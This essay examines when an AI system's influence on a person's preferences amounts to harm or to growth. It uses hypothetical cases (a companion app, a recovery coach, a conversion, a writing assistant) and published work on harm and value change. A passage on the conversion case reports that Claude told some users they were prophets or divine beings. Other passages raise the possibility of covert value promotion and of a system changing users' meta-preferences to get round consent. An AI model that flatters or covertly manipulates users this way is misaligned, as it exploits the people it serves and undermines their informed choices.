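Whether a change left someone worse off depends on the alternative. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes the most widely accepted definition of harm, which compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had not acted. The paper also allows comparison with a different default action or policy. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern similarly say in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that an event harms someone when it causes an outcome worse for them than a default level.

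People can disagree about which default to use when judging harm. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, an AI system that reads brain scans misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but a human would probably have saved this patient. The family compares the death with what would have happened under a human doctor. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength of their definition that it shows the dispute to be about the choice of default. Bradley, whom they quote, was more pessimistic, and proposed replacing the notion of harm with better-behaved ones because philosophers have had trouble defining it.

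The following invented scores measure how well the woman's second year in the city might go:

- with no companion, and mostly alone: 4
- with the companion she has: 6
- with a companion that encourages her to accept invitations: 8

The company can say that it helped her, because 6 is more than 4, but her old friends can say that it harmed her, because 6 is less than 8. The right comparison depends on the decision being made. A government considering a ban on companions needs to know how users would live without them, while an engineer choosing between two versions should compare those versions. Engineers who needed a baseline for measuring influence faced the same choice.

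The company might also say that a rival's app would have had the same effect on her, so its own made no difference. Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample. A military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have been no better off without the bombing, but the drone plainly harmed them. A good definition of harm therefore needs a more careful test of causation than whether the person would have been better off otherwise.

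Even with a default, the woman's earlier and later selves would still rate these years differently. Their disagreement matters less for losses that both recognise, such as debt or poor health.

### Whether the person could follow the reasons

If we can't agree on which self should judge a change, we can look for signs of growth in how it happened. One sign is that the person could follow the reasons for the change. The man could hear for himself what his tutor described, and could disagree.

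Sharma and colleagues used a similar idea to classify conversations with Claude. Under their instructions, a change of values is legitimate if, for example, the user pushes back, reaches a view that fits her deeper commitments, and says "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me". A change counts as distortion only if the user adopted a value because of the AI and later regretted or disowned it for that reason. They found no such cases in their main sample but warn that this doesn't mean there were none. The woman could not count as a case under this rule because she has no regrets.

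The words a person uses to describe a change in her preferences are also weak evidence of whether it was harm or growth. She may honestly say "You convinced me" after hearing a good argument, or feel sure she decided for herself after being skilfully flattered.

Some growth doesn't involve following reasons. A reserved man might get a dog and, a year later, be warmer towards everybody, without ever having considered an argument for warmth. The test could still count this as growth if he can see afterwards what is good about the change. But most people who are content with a change would pass that test, and so would a conspiracy theorist, so their reasons must also withstand accurate information and serious objections. With that addition, the test is good at identifying changes that depend on a mistake, but it can't settle a disagreement about what matters most.

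### Whose aims the influence served

Thaler calls techniques "sludge" when they serve the people using them at the expense of the people they influence. *Recognising the importance of preference change* explains that needless friction is a common form of sludge. A subscription that takes an hour to cancel would be an example. A change in preferences seems more like growth if the influence behind it served the user's aims rather than the provider's.

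But a change that profits a company can also help the user grow. A company that earns money from daily use of its language app may pester a user to practise every day, and after a year she can read novels in Spanish. Good intentions don't guarantee growth, since a free AI companion that a volunteer builds out of kindness could still draw lonely people away from their friends.

How a provider acts when its interests and the user's diverge is more revealing. A good music tutor would sometimes tell the man to close the app and go to a concert. But users can rarely check this for themselves. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) says his design for an AI advisor would rule out third-party interference, but concedes that it is hard to verify that a supposedly personal advisor isn't covertly promoting someone else's values.

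The user's aims may have changed along with her other preferences. We should judge whether the company served her by the aims she had when she installed the app, because they show what she wanted from it. Those aims can support a complaint against the company, but they don't determine how she should spend her evenings now.

### Whether options and abilities survived

Growth usually leaves people able to do at least as much as before. Nussbaum's list of capabilities reflects this concern with what people can do. But people value many changes that close off options. A woman who becomes a nun gives up marriage and most of her possessions, and she may be right to think that she has grown.

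Some lost skills hardly matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to her or act on her values.

This is a sensible way to decide which abilities to protect. The nun has kept the important ones if she can still think critically about her order and leave it. The woman with the companion is losing her ease around other people, which she would need to find out whether she could still enjoy having friends. That makes her loss more serious than losing the ability to navigate by the stars, even if she never misses it.

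### Whether the person could undo the change

People can take more risks with changes they can undo, but an irreversible change can still clearly be growth. Someone who learns to read, for example, can't go back to seeing letters as meaningless shapes. Reversibility protects us if a change turns out to be bad, so we need it less when we are more confident that the change is good.

A change can also be easy to undo in theory but not in practice. The woman could delete the app in a few seconds, but this wouldn't bring back the invitations or her wish to accept them. And she is unlikely to delete it, because she no longer sees a reason to.

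*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short discussions with a chatbot made some people's moral judgments stricter and others' more lenient, and that both effects were stronger two weeks later. The shift Rahman and colleagues measured faded quickly, but a company shouldn't assume the changes its own product causes will do the same.

### Whether the person wanted to change in that way

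In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Matija Franklin and three colleagues call a preference about one's own preferences a "meta-preference". Someone who wishes she didn't have racist instincts has a meta-preference. They also describe preference-change preferences, which concern how one's preferences change. For example, a man may want to like his job more but not want his employer to drug his coffee to make that happen. Lang makes a similar point about someone who wants to lose 20 pounds, but not within a month by any means necessary.

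*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, by two of the same researchers, applies this to recommender systems. A person can enjoy a film but wish she didn't, or dislike exercise but wish she liked it. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them, because disliking them rules out many dishes. A system that gradually gave that researcher a taste for mushrooms would be making a welcome change, and one that prevented the change would be unhelpful.

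They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. When preferences drift slowly, this would mean asking the woman every evening about a change too small to care about. It would be better to ask her at the start, and every few months afterwards, how she would and wouldn't like her preferences to change.

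As the researchers admit, a system could get round this by changing the user's meta-preferences first. A record of what she said at the start would help expose this, but it would not help someone whose meta-preferences were already bad for him. Suppose a gay man whose family taught him to be ashamed asks an AI coach to make him straight. He wants both the change and the method, but the coaching would probably still harm him. We can say his wish came from his family's pressure, but most wishes have origins like that, so we would also have to argue that there was nothing wrong with him to begin with.

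### Ammann on legitimate value change

A good process may be enough to make an influence acceptable, even though it can't guarantee a good result. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts by the researcher Nora Ammann, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

For Ammann, the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are good, so the examples all end with somebody loving jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz and listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Daniel's change is legitimate because he directed it himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it, whereas Elsa had little chance to do any of this.

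A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows Finley one video about it after another. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn anything, and the company's commercial interests helped determine which videos came next. Ammann places this case somewhere between the other two.

The companion case is most like Finley's. The woman was always free to stop, but people can correct a change only if they notice it. If the app had shown her every few months how her evenings were changing, the change would have been more legitimate on Ammann's account, even if she had carried on as before.

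The power to stop may matter less when someone deliberately gives it up. Suppose a man who gambles online asks a clinic to keep his phone for a month, even if he begs for it back. He can't change course during that month, but he chose that restriction. Ammann's account allows for degrees of legitimacy, so the example doesn't necessarily refute it, but it suggests that a person can direct a change without being able to stop it.

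Ammann's second worry, about preventing legitimate change, is easy to overlook. An assistant that suggests only new hobbies that suit someone's present tastes may keep him from something he could have learned to love. A company afraid of influencing its users might build such an assistant.

### Five cases

Three more hypothetical cases test the signs of growth. In the first, a man who drinks too much asks an AI coach to help him stop. It messages him every evening and helps him plan weekends away from the bar, and after a year he rarely wants a drink. In the second, a woman with no religion starts asking a chatbot about her late father's faith. After months of long conversations, she comes to believe and joins a congregation. In the third, a man who used to enjoy writing lets an AI assistant draft his emails, then his letters, then everything else. Two years later, he no longer wants to write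 without it.

| Case | Could follow the reasons | Served the person's aims | Kept options and abilities | Easy to undo | Wanted to change this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | For each evening, but not for the whole change | At first; less so if the company profits from her isolation | Fewer invitations, less ease in company | The app, yes; the friendships, no | No, she wanted a stopgap |
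| Music | Yes | Yes | Gained some | He may always love quartets, but can stop listening | Mostly, since he asked for lessons |
| Recovery | Yes | Yes | Gained many, but lost his drinking friends | Yes, dangerously so | Yes |
| Conversion | Only if she also heard good objections | Yes, if nobody was trying to convert her | Lost some and gained others | Costly once her friends share her faith | Unclear, since she wanted answers |
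| Writing | For each task, but not for the whole change | Partly, since it saved him time | Lost a skill | With months of practice | No |

Recovery does well in every column except the fourth, where being easy to undo is a drawback. The man could start drinking again tonight, and he would be safer if that were harder. His coach worked against what he wanted on many evenings, but it did so to serve a meta-preference he had before they started.

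In the conversion case, much depends on what the chatbot said. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude told users that they were prophets or divine beings. A woman who converted after such flattery would have little reason to trust her conversion. She would have more reason if the chatbot had explained the religion's main ideas and its critics' replies, and she had then talked with believers and former believers. Even so, whether she is better off may depend partly on whether the religion is true, and nothing in the table helps to determine that.

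The writing case is the hardest to classify. If the man wrote only to get messages across, losing the skill may do him no more harm than losing the ability to navigate by the stars. But many people find out what they think by writing, and for them it is one of the skills that Sharma and colleagues would protect. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites a paper by Ferdman that treats the loss of human capacities as a structural threat to flourishing. The man has also lost the pleasure he took in writing, even if his letters are better now.

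### When the signs conflict

Kanwal and Tran propose another requirement, that a system should not increase the conflict between a person's immediate wants and longer-term commitments. The coach meets it, because the man's cravings faded and his wish to stay sober remained. But the companion may meet it too. The woman used to want friends but preferred to stay in, and she is at peace now because she stopped wanting friends. Inner conflict can end when a person gives up either the want or the commitment, so its absence doesn't show that the person kept the right one.

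None of the five signs is necessary for growth. The man with the dog did not change in response to reasons, the language app served its maker, the nun gave up options, and nobody can undo learning to read. Someone can also grow in a way he never wanted, as when a man comfortable with his prejudices loses them by working alongside the people he despised.

A change can meet all five conditions and still leave someone worse off. Suppose a woman asks an AI coach to help her become more ambitious. She understands the advice, the coach serves only her, she learns new skills, she could easily return to her old way of life, and this is how she wanted to change. She then spends five years working for promotions that go to other people, and ends up less happy than if she had never asked, even though the coach did nothing wrong.

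The signs are therefore better evidence about whether an influence was acceptable than about whether it did any good. When they conflict, how much each one matters depends on what could go wrong. Being able to undo a change matters most when nobody knows whether the change is good, and it matters little for a recovering drinker. The user's own wishes about how to change deserve less weight if they grew out of shame or pressure. In the companion example, most of the signs agree and the case against the company is fairly strong, but it doesn't follow that the woman should now give up her companion.

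### Different judges for different questions

Choosing between a person's earlier and later selves is hard partly because people expect one of them to answer every question. Before an influence begins, people have to decide whether to permit it, and only the earlier self can be asked then. Her informed consent should determine which kinds of influence a company may use on her, but she needn't approve every result in advance.

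Once someone has changed, her present self has the better claim to judge her preferences. The woman's friends can still argue with her, but they shouldn't delete the app. If the company influenced her wrongly, she has a complaint against it, but that doesn't entitle others to change her back. Keswani and colleagues suggest that designers should take account of legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and might ignore illegitimate ones. This makes sense for their example of allocating kidneys, where a manipulated preference could lead to a stranger's death. It would be a harsh rule for how someone spends her own evenings, because a preference formed through wrongful influence may still be the one that makes her life go well.

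Designers face a different problem, because they build systems for large numbers of people who will change in ways nobody can fully predict. They can't consult each person's later self, and they shouldn't hold everyone to what they wanted on the first day. They can record what users originally wanted, show users how their habits have changed, and make it easy to leave. They can also aim for what almost any idealized self would want, such as accurate information. Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence, such as a companion someone talks to every night, than for tools with slight and passing effects.

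These questions sometimes arise together. Suppose the woman asks the company to make her companion more affectionate. She has already changed, so her present wish counts. But more affection would also be a new influence, and she is now the earlier self relative to it. The company should tell her how this influence has affected other users and ask which further changes she would accept. She might want the affection but also want to keep what remains of her interest in her colleagues. If the company can't make the companion more affectionate without undermining that interest, it should tell her before it changes anything.
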